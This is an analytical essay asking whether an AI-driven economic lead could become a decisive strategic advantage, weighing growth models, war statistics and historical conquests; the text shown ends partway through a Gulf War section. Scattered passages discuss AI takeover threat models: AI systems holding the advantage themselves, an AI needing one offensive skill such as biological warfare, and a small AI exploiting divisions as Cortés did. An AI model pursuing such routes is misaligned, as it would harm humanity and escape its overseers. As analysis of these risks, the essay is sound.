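# Does an AI-driven economic lead become a decisive strategic advantage?

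## What would it mean for an economic lead to become a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2014, in an argument about a machine far more intelligent than any human. Many later writers start from the economy instead. They expect AI to make some country, company or set of AI systems enormously productive, and they expect (or fear) that this productivity will then turn into power over everyone else. Whether it would is a question of growth economics, military history and domestic politics. People who disagree about the answer are often answering different versions of it.

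### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It need not be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, because a very large, cheap workforce of competent AI systems might be enough. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Some definitions also include physical work. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour in production. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, 2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also includes physical labour. Factories and armies need physical work as well as cognitive work, so a conclusion about AGI with robots may not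 hold for AI that can do only cognitive work.

Bostrom defines a DSA as advantages sufficient to enable the actor holding them "to achieve complete world domination". The ability to win a particular war falls well short of this, and so does the predominance the United States enjoyed after the Cold War. An actor can also have a DSA without using it. Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, but did not use it to subdue the other powers. He thought a human organisation in that position might hold back because of the cost, uncertainty about the outcome, aversion to risk, or the worry among conspirators that a smaller clique will later throw out the rest, and that an AI system might have fewer such inhibitions.

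A decisive economic advantage (DEA) is Sytsma's term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in the time that matters. Here too, the term refers to a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader intends to use it. A shorter companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds the caveat that the underlying model tracks gaps in income, not military or geopolitical power. So even if a DEA came about exactly as the model allows, inferring a DSA from it would require further argument.

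It is easy to overlook what a decisive strategic advantage requires beyond an economic lead, because everyday talk about "winning" doesn't distinguish between being richer than others, being able to defeat them, and governing them. The United States produces many hundreds of times as much as North Korea and has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Winning a war also doesn't give the winner control of the defeated country. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. An American-led coalition destroyed the fourth-largest army in the world in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead. But the coalition stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. Ruling Iraq would have required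 administrators, police and a long occupation, or machines that could do the same work.

Advocates of an AI race rarely use Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage". They tend to write about a "decisive military advantage" or a "durable" one, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats this as equivalent to Bostrom's concept. That seems a fair reading of what some advocates hope for, but it blurs a distinction, because a military advantage could be decisive in every foreseeable war and still leave most of the world governing itself.

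### Why the economic version needs an extra step

Bostrom's argument hardly relied on economic growth. If an AI system goes from roughly human ability to vast superiority in hours, days or weeks, the first project to begin this "takeoff" will almost certainly finish before a second one starts, and for a while its system will have no equal. The rest of the world will still be much as it was, with ordinary armies and intelligence services, and the system's superiority is supposed to be so general that it would win any particular contest.

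Later writers relaxed the assumption about speed. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), pointed out that a sudden leap would be enough for a DSA but is not necessary. An AI system might need only one offensive skill that exceeds humanity's defences, such as biological warfare, if it could also keep itself running afterwards without human-run power stations. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a DSA could arise even if progress were gradual and continuous.

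If progress is gradual, however, the world has time to adapt as AI improves. Several states and many firms would have systems nearly as good as the best. The states' armed forces would be using them, and governments would have watched the leader's growth figures for years. Unlike Bostrom's system, which could take on an unprepared world, an economic leader would face rivals richer and better equipped than anyone today. We can't assume that the leader would be superior in every contest, so anyone who argues that its lead would be decisive has to explain how economic change would give it control.

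### The links in the chain

Written out in full, the step looks something like this.

1. The lead lasts or grows. This fails if others copy, buy or steal what the leader has before the leader can make use of it.
2. The lead becomes better weapons, or more of them. This conversion fails if research runs ahead of testing, production and training, or if the leader's wealth consists of things with little military use.
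3. The weapons overcome deterrence and resistance. A leader with a hundred times as many drones may still lose its cities to a few surviving missiles, and an occupied population may refuse to cooperate.
4. Rivals fail to stop it. They could form alliances, sabotage data centres, bargain while they still have something to bargain with, or go to war early.
5. Some actor can direct the result. A president, a board, a faction or an AI system has to be able to turn the whole apparatus to one purpose. This fails if courts, legislators, officers and allies pull in different directions, or if the AI systems do not do as they are told.

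Any of these five links can fail while the other four hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it did, the whole chain holds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration. It would be a mistake to estimate the five chances separately and multiply them, because the same factor can affect several links. A very large lead would make several of them more likely to hold, as would AI systems that followed one person's orders without question. A small lead could make all of them less likely to hold.

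Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar chain for competition in general. In his version, superior AI must first yield a specific competitive advantage, and somebody must then have a workable theory of how that advantage leads to victory against an opponent who is trying to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to provide some decisive advantages, but thinks that bottlenecks outside AI, countermeasures and the small size of the lead will limit their number. His standard of success is much lower than Bostrom's, since it includes things like making a profit.

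Forethought's essay describes a possible shortcut, in which one country outgrows all the others and obtains a DSA without aggression or breaking any international norm. That country would not need to convert its wealth into weapons or defeat anyone's deterrent. It would still need its rivals not to intervene, and Davidson explicitly sets aside the possibility that they would do so militarily. Even if they did not, outgrowing them might not produce a DSA. A country with 99% of world output could outbid a small neighbour for almost anything, but it could not safely give that neighbour orders if the neighbour had two hundred nuclear warheads. So rich a country may eventually build a defence against the warheads, but its advantage would then depend on weapons after all.

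### Who would hold the advantage

A state, or a bloc of states, is the most familiar candidate for gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It already has armed forces, tax revenue and territory, so it can start converting an economic lead into such an advantage at once. A bloc may be larger than any single state, but its members have to stay together, and each may wonder who would be excluded next. Winning abroad also does not settle who rules at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that a state that "wins" an AI race might not be able to remain internally stable.

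A company or a small group would begin with much less. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He estimated that if the team became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. He also thought an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize anyone else's. Another commenter objected that a project might not need close to half the world economy if it could target a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. A small group might also avoid the problem by taking over a state that is already ahead.

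Finally, the AI systems themselves could hold the advantage. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect one actor to dominate and people who expect human extinction agree about much of the technology, but disagree about whether its operators would stay in control of a superintelligent system. If they did not, a country could appear to be far ahead on every economic measure while the AI systems held the advantage.

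### Three ways to measure a lead

The simplest measure is the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's. Sytsma classifies a run of his model as severe when one bloc's income reaches a hundred times the other's. Davidson has in mind one country producing more than 99% of world output, which is almost the same ratio but compares that country with all others combined.

A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. If both are on the same path of steady growth, the two measures have a simple relation. Let *L* be the lead in years and *D* the time in which output doubles. Then the ratio of outputs is

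$$R = 2^{L/D}.$$

Forethought roughly estimates that output has recently doubled about every 30 years. At that pace, an economy one year ahead of its rival produces only about 1.02 times as much. If output doubled every year, the same lead would mean a ratio of 2, and if it doubled every month, about 4,100. Short leads therefore look more dangerous when growth is fast. Aschenbrenner uses this reasoning when he claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could match the coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, because he expects a century of military progress to fit into less than a decade.

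The formula is misleading when countries differ in size. American output is about eight times British output, which is three doublings, or a lead of ninety years at thirty years per doubling. But British technology is plainly not ninety years behind, since most of the difference in output comes from America's larger population.

It also assumes that growth is steady. Bostrom gave an example of uneven growth in which two projects each need a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each project takes nine months to reach the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. Progress then speeds up, and the project covers the remaining distance in three months. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months away from that speed-up. So a six-month lead may be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how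 far along the projects are.

A third measure is the stock of unshared ideas, meaning what the leader knows how to do and the follower does not. Kokotajlo's argument depends mostly on this measure. A thief who copied a trained model might quickly erase a lead that took years of private research to build, though the leader would still have its data centres and factories. A milder example came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. In this case, the race would have looked nearly level if one compared only models, despite a clear gap in chips.

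### The main positions

Aschenbrenner makes one of the boldest claims, writing in Situational Awareness that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean complete military dominance, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. Davidson thinks a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Sytsma considers a self-reinforcing economic lead a robust possibility, but not inevitable.

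Others instead expect AI to transform the economy and its gains to spread, as those of earlier technologies did, because rivals can invest, imitate and move their resources. They see the speed of this process as the only real uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* adds that the United States and China, which lead in frontier models, will not necessarily gain the most from them. According to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human tasks but will not produce military technology with which one actor could prevail over all others.

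Other critics focus on what happens after a country reaches the frontier. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organisations. They argue that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, but conclude that a race for it would raise the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy.

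## Do richer states win wars?

A country's output affects a war only through what the country does with it. The relation can be written as

$$M = Y \times s \times e,$$

where *M* is the military force a state can field, *Y* is its output, *s* is the share of output it spends on force, and *e* is the efficiency of that spending, meaning how much usable force each dollar buys. This is true by definition, because *e* absorbs everything that *Y* and *s* leave out: prices, corruption, weapon design, training, generalship. It is still useful, since it shows where an economic lead can leak away.

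Suppose one state produces $20 trillion a year and spends 3% of it on its armed forces, while its rival produces $5 trillion and spends 12%. Each has a military budget of $600 billion, despite the fourfold difference in output. If the rival also pays its soldiers less, or wastes less on bad projects, it may get the larger force. The richer state could raise its own share to 12% and outspend the rival four to one, but it would have to be willing to, and it would need time to turn the money into weapons and trained people. Ships and missiles also last for decades, so two states with equal annual budgets today may have very unequal forces.

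### Measuring power

Testing whether the stronger side wins requires a measure of strength. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is the obvious one. Political scientists have more often used the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. Large countries tend to score high on both. On the composite index, China has ranked above the United States since the 1990s, when it was still a poor country with a much weaker navy and air force.

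Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that such gross indicators mislead because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. A billion people produce a great deal, but they also have to be fed, policed and governed, and a state can't spend those resources on anything else. As a rough stand-in for what is left over, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Since GDP per head is *Y* divided by population *N*, the index is

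$$Y \times \frac{Y}{N} = \frac{Y^2}{N}.$$

Beckley measures a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per capita, so if two countries have equal output, the one with half the people scores twice as high. He finds that net measures like this predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past two centuries better than gross measures.

China's war with Japan shows how total output and Beckley's index can differ. According to figures in Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998), China without Manchuria produced about 1.4 times as much as Japan and its colonies in 1938. But China's income per head was less than half as high, so Beckley's index puts the Japanese empire ahead by about 1.6 to 1. Japan won most of the battles but never defeated China.

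Harrison argues that income per head matters because a poor country's economy tends to fall apart under massive attack. Most of its people work on farms that produce little beyond their own needs. As industry switches to weapons, the towns have less to trade with the peasants for food, and food disappears from the towns. The government lacks the officials and transport to ration what remains. Britain had a smaller economy than Germany and imported much of its food and fuel, but it was rich enough to manage these problems, and it devoted more than half its national income to the war without a major breakdown.

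The Soviet Union is a difficult case for both accounts. In 1938 it produced about as much as Germany with more than twice as many people, so Germany scores about 2.3 times as high on Beckley's index. Harrison writes that, by every precedent, the Soviet economy should have collapsed in 1941. He attributes its survival to its size, Allied aid, and a system of coercion, planning and national feeling that kept food moving to the towns. Beckley's index is right more often than GDP, but it was badly wrong about this war, the largest land war ever fought.

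### The Second World War, year by year

Harrison also provides the best-known evidence that the bigger economy wins. The first two columns of ratios below are his. The last column comes from multiplying his output figures for the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany, Italy and Japan by the share of income each spent on the war, in the years for which he gives all six shares. It is rough because the shares use different price bases and it leaves out France and Austria.

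| Year | Allied to Axis GDP | Soviet to German GDP | Allied to Axis military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 | – |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 | – |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 | – |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 | – |

(Some accounts still give 3.3 for 1944. That figure comes from the published book, where, as Harrison notes in *Economics of WW2*, his data page, a spreadsheet error affected the Soviet numbers.)

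The GDP ratio hardly changed between 1940 and 1942, but the military spending ratio roughly doubled, mostly because the United States raised its military spending from 2% of its income to about 32%. The economic advantage existed from the start but had little military effect for two years.

Harrison's early ratios also group the great powers as they stood in 1942, so the Allied total for 1940 includes the Soviet Union and the United States, which were not yet fighting Germany. After France fell, Britain was the only great power fighting Germany and Italy. Its home economy was then only a little over half the size of theirs combined (counting Austria with Germany, and leaving out the British Empire and whatever Germany took from France). The Allies gained their large economic lead because Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. Whether the richer side wins depends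 a good deal on which countries end up on each side, but a ratio calculated afterwards is based on alliances that have already formed.

GDP doesn't explain the first part of the Second World War. According to Harrison, purely military factors such as surprise, speed and fighting skill counted for more than economic ones until late 1941 or 1942, and they brought Germany and Japan close to complete success. He says the Axis fell short mainly because of its own military failures rather than economic weakness. The larger economies wore down the smaller ones only after that, in a long war of attrition. Even then, German and Japanese troops fought so well that the Western Allies needed roughly a three-to-one advantage over the forces opposing them before they could be confident of winning.

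GDP explains the outcome on the eastern front least well. In 1942 and 1943, when the Red Army turned the war around, the Soviet economy was about 0.7 times the size of Germany's, and by the same rough arithmetic its military spending was about 0.6 times Germany's. Yet Soviet factories made more tanks and guns than German ones. American and British aid, which Soviet GDP doesn't include, explains part of the Soviet success. Much of the rest must come from *e*, since the Soviet Union got more weapons for what it spent.

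Harrison concludes that economics ultimately determined the outcome. That is a reasonable judgement about this war, but the table follows a single case for eight years, so the years don't count as separate tests. It supports the claim that a coalition with two or three times its opponent's output will probably win if it survives the opening campaigns, stays together and chooses to mobilise.

### When the strong side loses

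In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft collected 200 "asymmetric" wars fought between 1800 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. The stronger side won 71.5% of them.

His measure of power contains no economic data because, he notes, figures for economic output do not go back far enough. Instead, he multiplies a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's product, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and counts a war as asymmetric if the halved figure is at least five times the weaker side's product. Before halving, the stronger side's product must therefore be at least ten times the weaker side's. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since a state with 3.2 times as many people as its enemy and 3.2 times as many soldiers would meet it (3.2 × 3.2 is a little over 10).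 Each of those leads is about the size of the Allies' lead in GDP in 1944.

The record changes a good deal over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

The last drop, from 28 wins in 43 wars to 21 in 43, is a difference of only seven wins, so it is weak evidence on its own. The decline over the whole two centuries is stronger evidence. The percentages also depend on unsettled judgments about what counts as a win. The four periods add up to 141 wins in 198 wars. The overall rate of 71.5% also includes Afghanistan and Iraq in the early 2000s, and it is correct only if both count as victories for the stronger side. Arreguín-Toft presents the American campaign in Afghanistan as a war won in a few months, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

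Arreguín-Toft argues that strong states sometimes lose wars because the match between the two sides' strategies matters more than their relative power. A strong state can attack the enemy's forces conventionally or target the population's will to resist, for instance by killing civilians, which he calls barbarism. A weak state can defend conventionally or turn to guerrilla warfare. If both sides fight conventionally, the larger army tends to win quickly. Barbarism against guerrillas also tends to favour the strong, since guerrillas depend on the population. But when a conventional army chases guerrillas who avoid battle, the war drags on.

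Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that delay hurts the strong side because the stakes are unequal. The weak side may be fighting for its survival and will accept terrible losses. The strong side has much less to lose, so a long and costly war creates pressure at home to leave. Arreguín-Toft thinks unequal stakes explain why strong states sometimes lose, but not why they began to lose more often. He also doubts that they lose more often because authoritarian states, which are said to fight such wars better, have become rarer. Democracies restrict liberties in wartime and dictatorships sometimes relax them, so the two may not differ consistently.

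His statistics support the strategic argument, but less fully than the thesis needs. A table from the book, reproduced in a reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013), shows that the strong side won 76.8% of the 151 wars in which the two sides used the same kind of approach, and 36.4% of the 22 wars in which they used opposite kinds. Because the second figure is based on only 22 wars, its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 57%. Mismatched strategies do seem to make defeat more likely, but the percentages imply that 35 of the strong side's 49 defeats happened when the approaches matched.

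### What these wars can tell us about a lead from AI

Some people expect AI to produce economic leads far larger than any Harrison studied. His highest ratio is 5 to 1, in a year when Germany and Japan were already collapsing, whereas Sytsma classes a lead as severe at 100 to 1. Arreguín-Toft's sample includes some wars between enormously unequal opponents, but he puts every war above his threshold into one group. His win rates therefore don't show whether the stronger side does better at 100 to 1 than at 10 to 1, and we certainly can't extrapolate from them to much larger leads.

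The identity is more helpful here than the statistics, because a country can spend only so much of its income on war. Germany spent 70% of its national income on the war in 1943 and Japan 76% in 1944, and both economies broke down soon afterwards. If a follower can spend at most 75%, it can match the budget of a leader that has 25 times its output and spends 3%. If the leader has 100 times the follower's output, its budget would be four times the follower's at 3%, and forty times at 30%. So once the lead is large enough, a follower can't keep up by spending a larger share of its income. It would have to get much more from each dollar, or find a cheaper goal than matching the leader's forces, such as making an attack too painful to be worthwhile.

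Moderate and extreme leads seem to differ in this respect, which gives some support to the view that a very large economic advantage could be decisive. But this difference concerns budgets, and strong states have lost wars against opponents they outspent many times over, usually because they were unwilling to use more than a small part of their strength. Those defeats are weak evidence of what a state could do in a conflict it considered vital, because they mostly show how states act when the gains would be modest and the losses are visible at home.

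AI might weaken much of the domestic pressure that Mack described, because a long war would kill fewer of the leading state's citizens if machines did most of the fighting. Arreguín-Toft's data would then be a poor guide, since they come from wars in which strong states had to send people to fight. Other sources of resistance would remain, such as nationalism, which he mentions as another possible reason for the trend. A population that refuses foreign rule would not obviously become more willing to accept it because the foreign state is richer.

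Beckley's index squares output, so a country whose production rose tenfold with a constant population would score a hundred times higher. The formula treats people as the main cost of running an economy, which is sensible when people do the work. If AI systems and robots did it, much of the extra output might go on chips, electricity and replacement machines. In that case the hundredfold gain would be an overestimate, perhaps a very large one, because the population figure doesn't reflect those costs.

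Win rates also depend on which disputes become wars. A state that expects to be crushed will often give in first, and neither dataset includes concessions made without a battle. Consider a hypothetical 100 disputes at a very high ratio. The weaker side yields in 90 of them. It fights in the other 10 because it has mountains, a patron, or reason to think its enemy will lose interest, and it wins 5. A researcher who counted only wars would find the strong side winning half the time, although it got its way in 95 of the 100 disputes. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A strong state may leave alone the opponents who could hurt it most, and almost none of the wars in these studies set one nuclear-armed state against another, so the win rate could overstate the strong side's advantage.

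Most of the victories in Arreguín-Toft's sample were limited. A state that puts down a rebellion or takes a province has won the war but may be no closer to ruling its other rivals. The data list each war separately and don't record whether one victory made the next easier or led the remaining states to unite against the winner. Finding out whether a lead can grow into dominance requires following particular leading states over decades.

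## Which past leads became dominance, and which did not?

Following a leading state over time means asking how large its lead was, what the lead consisted of, how long it took to become dominance, and what helped or stopped it. The outcomes range from a forced trade treaty to direct rule and should not be treated as equivalent.

Most writers measure the size of a lead using the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output, which cover most of the world over two thousand years and adjust for differences in prices. The table uses his figures. "Leader" means the side with the better weapons or the greater wealth.

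| Leader | Other side | Year | Leader's share of world output | Other side's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | India | 1500 | 0.2% | 24% | 0.01 |
| Spain | Mexico | 1500 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.4 |
| Britain | China | 1820 | 5% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Britain | Germany | 1870 | 9% | 6.5% | 1.4 |
| United States | Soviet Union | 1950 | 27% | 10% | 2.9 |
| United States | Iraq | 1990 | 21% | 0.2% | over 100 |

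The early figures are very rough. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* notes that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contain much guesswork, or "controlled conjectures". *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* estimates Chinese income from records made at the time, but still describes its results as less certain than those for modern Europe and North America. China's lead over Britain in total output is much more certain than the exact shares. China had about eighteen times as many people in 1820, so British income per head would have had to be about eighteen times China's for the totals to match, and Maddison puts it at less than three times.

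### Britain and Qing China

Britain fought the First Opium War (1839–42) far from home with a small force. The main expedition reached the Chinese coast in June 1840 with about 4,000 soldiers, and reinforcements later brought the total to more than 10,000. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangzi River, cutting the grain route to Beijing. They then threatened Nanjing, and the emperor's envoys signed a treaty in August.

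Britain led in ships, artillery, drilled infantry and the ability to supply all three from India. Only a small part of this lead came from new industry, since most of the fleet was still wooden sailing ships. But a few steamers could tow those ships up rivers where the Chinese had not expected them.

The Qing state had far more men but could use few of them. According to Hot Air's *China is a paper dragon* (2021), its army numbered 800,000, but most of the troops were occupied with rebels and bandits, and local uprisings averaged 25 a year. Most of China's output also went to basic subsistence. Beckley uses the case to support his index of power, which he says puts Britain far ahead. The Composite Index of National Capability, by contrast, shows China overtaking Britain in 1907, shortly before the Chinese government collapsed.

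Beckley's index seems to fit the First Opium War less well than what followed. With Maddison's figures, it puts China ahead by about two to one in 1820 and Britain ahead by about three to one in 1870. Britain therefore won the war when the index was, on these figures, close to even, which suggests that ships and organisation mattered more than surplus wealth.

The First Opium War gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and a large indemnity. Later agreements limited Chinese tariffs and exempted British subjects from Chinese courts. Britain coerced China over trade but did not govern it or try to, so its power fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

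But the lead lasted. China's Self-Strengthening Movement of 1865–95 tried to build the industry needed for defence, but the Hoover Institution's *The Puzzle of Prosperity* judges it too little, too late. China had modern German-built battleships by 1894 but still lost the war that began that year against Japan, which had reorganised its government and army as well as buying weapons. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could open a gap between countries like the one industrialisation opened. If it did, the Chinese case suggests that a follower could buy the leader's technology and still remain behind for decades.

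### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor and ruled through him. The Spanish needed another forty years to complete their control. These are the clearest cases here of a small force coming to rule millions of people directly.

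*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the three conquerors to argue that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. Kokotajlo was replying to a model of conquest in which one party needs more power than everyone else combined. The Spanish had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought one another along the way. Their steel, horses and guns were new to their opponents but far from invincible. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the Spanish also won because they were better at strategy and diplomacy, having done this sort of thing before.

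Some readers, among them Matthew Barnett, replied that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlán in 1520, after its people had driven the Spanish out, and killed the new emperor and many of his soldiers. An epidemic had also swept through the Inca empire, which was fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his claim might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he repeated that his overall opinion had not changed.

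Local allies are another problem for the precedent. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that these allies fought for their own ends and that the conquest remained incomplete for a long time. In that light, Cortés joined a large rebellion, helped to organise it, and then took control of the winning side, rather than defeating a large empire with a small army.

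This makes the case less useful as evidence about military technology. Its political implications are perhaps more worrying, because someone who can exploit existing conflicts doesn't need to outproduce the whole opposing population. But this works only if the population is already divided and willing to trust the newcomer, and we can't tell from Mexico how often those conditions hold.

Kokotajlo's third case is meant to rule out disease as the explanation. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without the help of a plague or a civil war. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo says that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year, leaving the Red Sea open to rival traders, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Portugal gained a chain of forts and a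 large share of the spice trade but never ruled the Indian, Persian or Ottoman lands behind the coast, which is roughly what one would expect from a lead in ships.

### Britain at its industrial peak

Around 1860 Britain could not dictate terms to its neighbours, even though it produced about half the world's iron and coal and had the strongest navy. Its empire was also still growing, partly because the East India Company had conquered much of India for Britain.

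In 1864 Prussia and Austria went to war with Denmark over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had hinted the year before that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight more than just Denmark. When the attack came, France would not join in and Britain's army could not stop Prussia alone, so Britain stayed out and Denmark lost.

The limited size of Britain's lead explains much of why it did not dominate the other European powers. Britain was far ahead in a few industries, but by Maddison's figures it produced only 9% of world output in 1870, against about 20% for Russia, France and Germany together. It also spent a small share of its income on its forces, relied on volunteers, and kept many of its soldiers in the colonies. The technology behind its wealth had also spread to its rivals. Prussia moved its armies by rail and armed them with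 modern rifles, so a British expedition would have faced an industrial opponent fighting near its own territory.

British governments wanted to stop any other power from ruling the continent rather than rule it themselves, which would have cost much more. So it is hard to say how much of the continent a more ambitious Britain could have dominated, although the output figures suggest it would have faced a coalition with a larger economy than its own.

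### The United States before 1898

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. For most of that time the United States had a very small army. Fareed Zakaria notes in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that its army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and that its navy was smaller than Italy's even though American industry was about thirteen times as large.

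American leaders did have plans to expand. President Grant's government negotiated a treaty to annex Santo Domingo, now the Dominican Republic, but the Senate rejected it in 1870. A treaty to buy the Danish West Indies also failed. Zakaria examines each opportunity for expansion and finds that the United States passed up most of those that arose before 1889 and took most of those that arose in the following two decades.

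He explains the change by distinguishing national power, which is everything a country has, from state power, which is the part its government can extract and direct. After the Civil War the federal government had heavy debts, a small bureaucracy and a presidency that Congress could easily block. The country grew rich well before its government could use the wealth. In the earlier identity, *Y* rose quickly while *s* remained very low.

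Zakaria also cites this case as evidence against the theory that states expand because they feel threatened, since the United States expanded most when it was fairly safe. One country can't settle that dispute, but there was clearly a delay of about twenty-five years between the United States becoming the largest industrial economy and its war with Spain in 1898. The United States won that war in under four months, then spent more than three years fighting Filipinos who did not want American rule to replace Spanish rule.

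### The American nuclear monopoly

The years 1945 to 1949 are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a large enough lead automatically becomes dominance. The United States produced roughly half the world's manufactured goods in 1945, and no other country had nuclear weapons until August 1949. Bostrom used this period as his example of an unused advantage, but historians have found that the nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked.

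The United States had very few atomic bombs in the first years after the war. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. It stored them unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Through 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them, all from a single unit in New Mexico.

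In May 1949 a committee of officers led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. They expected 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. But they did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender, and they expected its army to remain able to advance into Western Europe. The likely result was a long war in which America's allies would suffer first.

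The United States had also given up most of its conventional strength. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, under pressure from soldiers and families who wanted the war to be over. Military spending fell from well over a third of national output to under 4%. Rebuilding the army for a war the United States had started would have been extremely unpopular.

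The US government wanted to keep the industrial regions of Western Europe and Japan out of Soviet hands, not to conquer. Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) describes officials pursuing this goal mainly through aid and alliances, and they largely succeeded. Some officers and commentators favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and Marc Trachtenberg has shown that this view was more common than people once thought. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

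The American nuclear monopoly also did little to make the Soviet Union more compliant. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it made them more stubborn, because Stalin was determined not to appear intimidated.

The timing matters for arguments about AI. In 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, so those who worried about the end of the monopoly believed they had several more years. The American stockpile reached about 170 in 1949 and 300 in 1950, so the United States took about as long to build a large arsenal as the Soviet Union took to build its first bomb. A faster American programme might have produced a real chance of military victory before 1949, but not the occupation forces needed to govern the Soviet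 Union. We also don't know whether an American government with better odds would have acted on them.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 war against Iraq as his model of a technological gap. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the result was extraordinary. By his count, the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Even the most accurate published forecast overestimated losses by a factor of three. But Biddle argues that technology alone can't explain the result.

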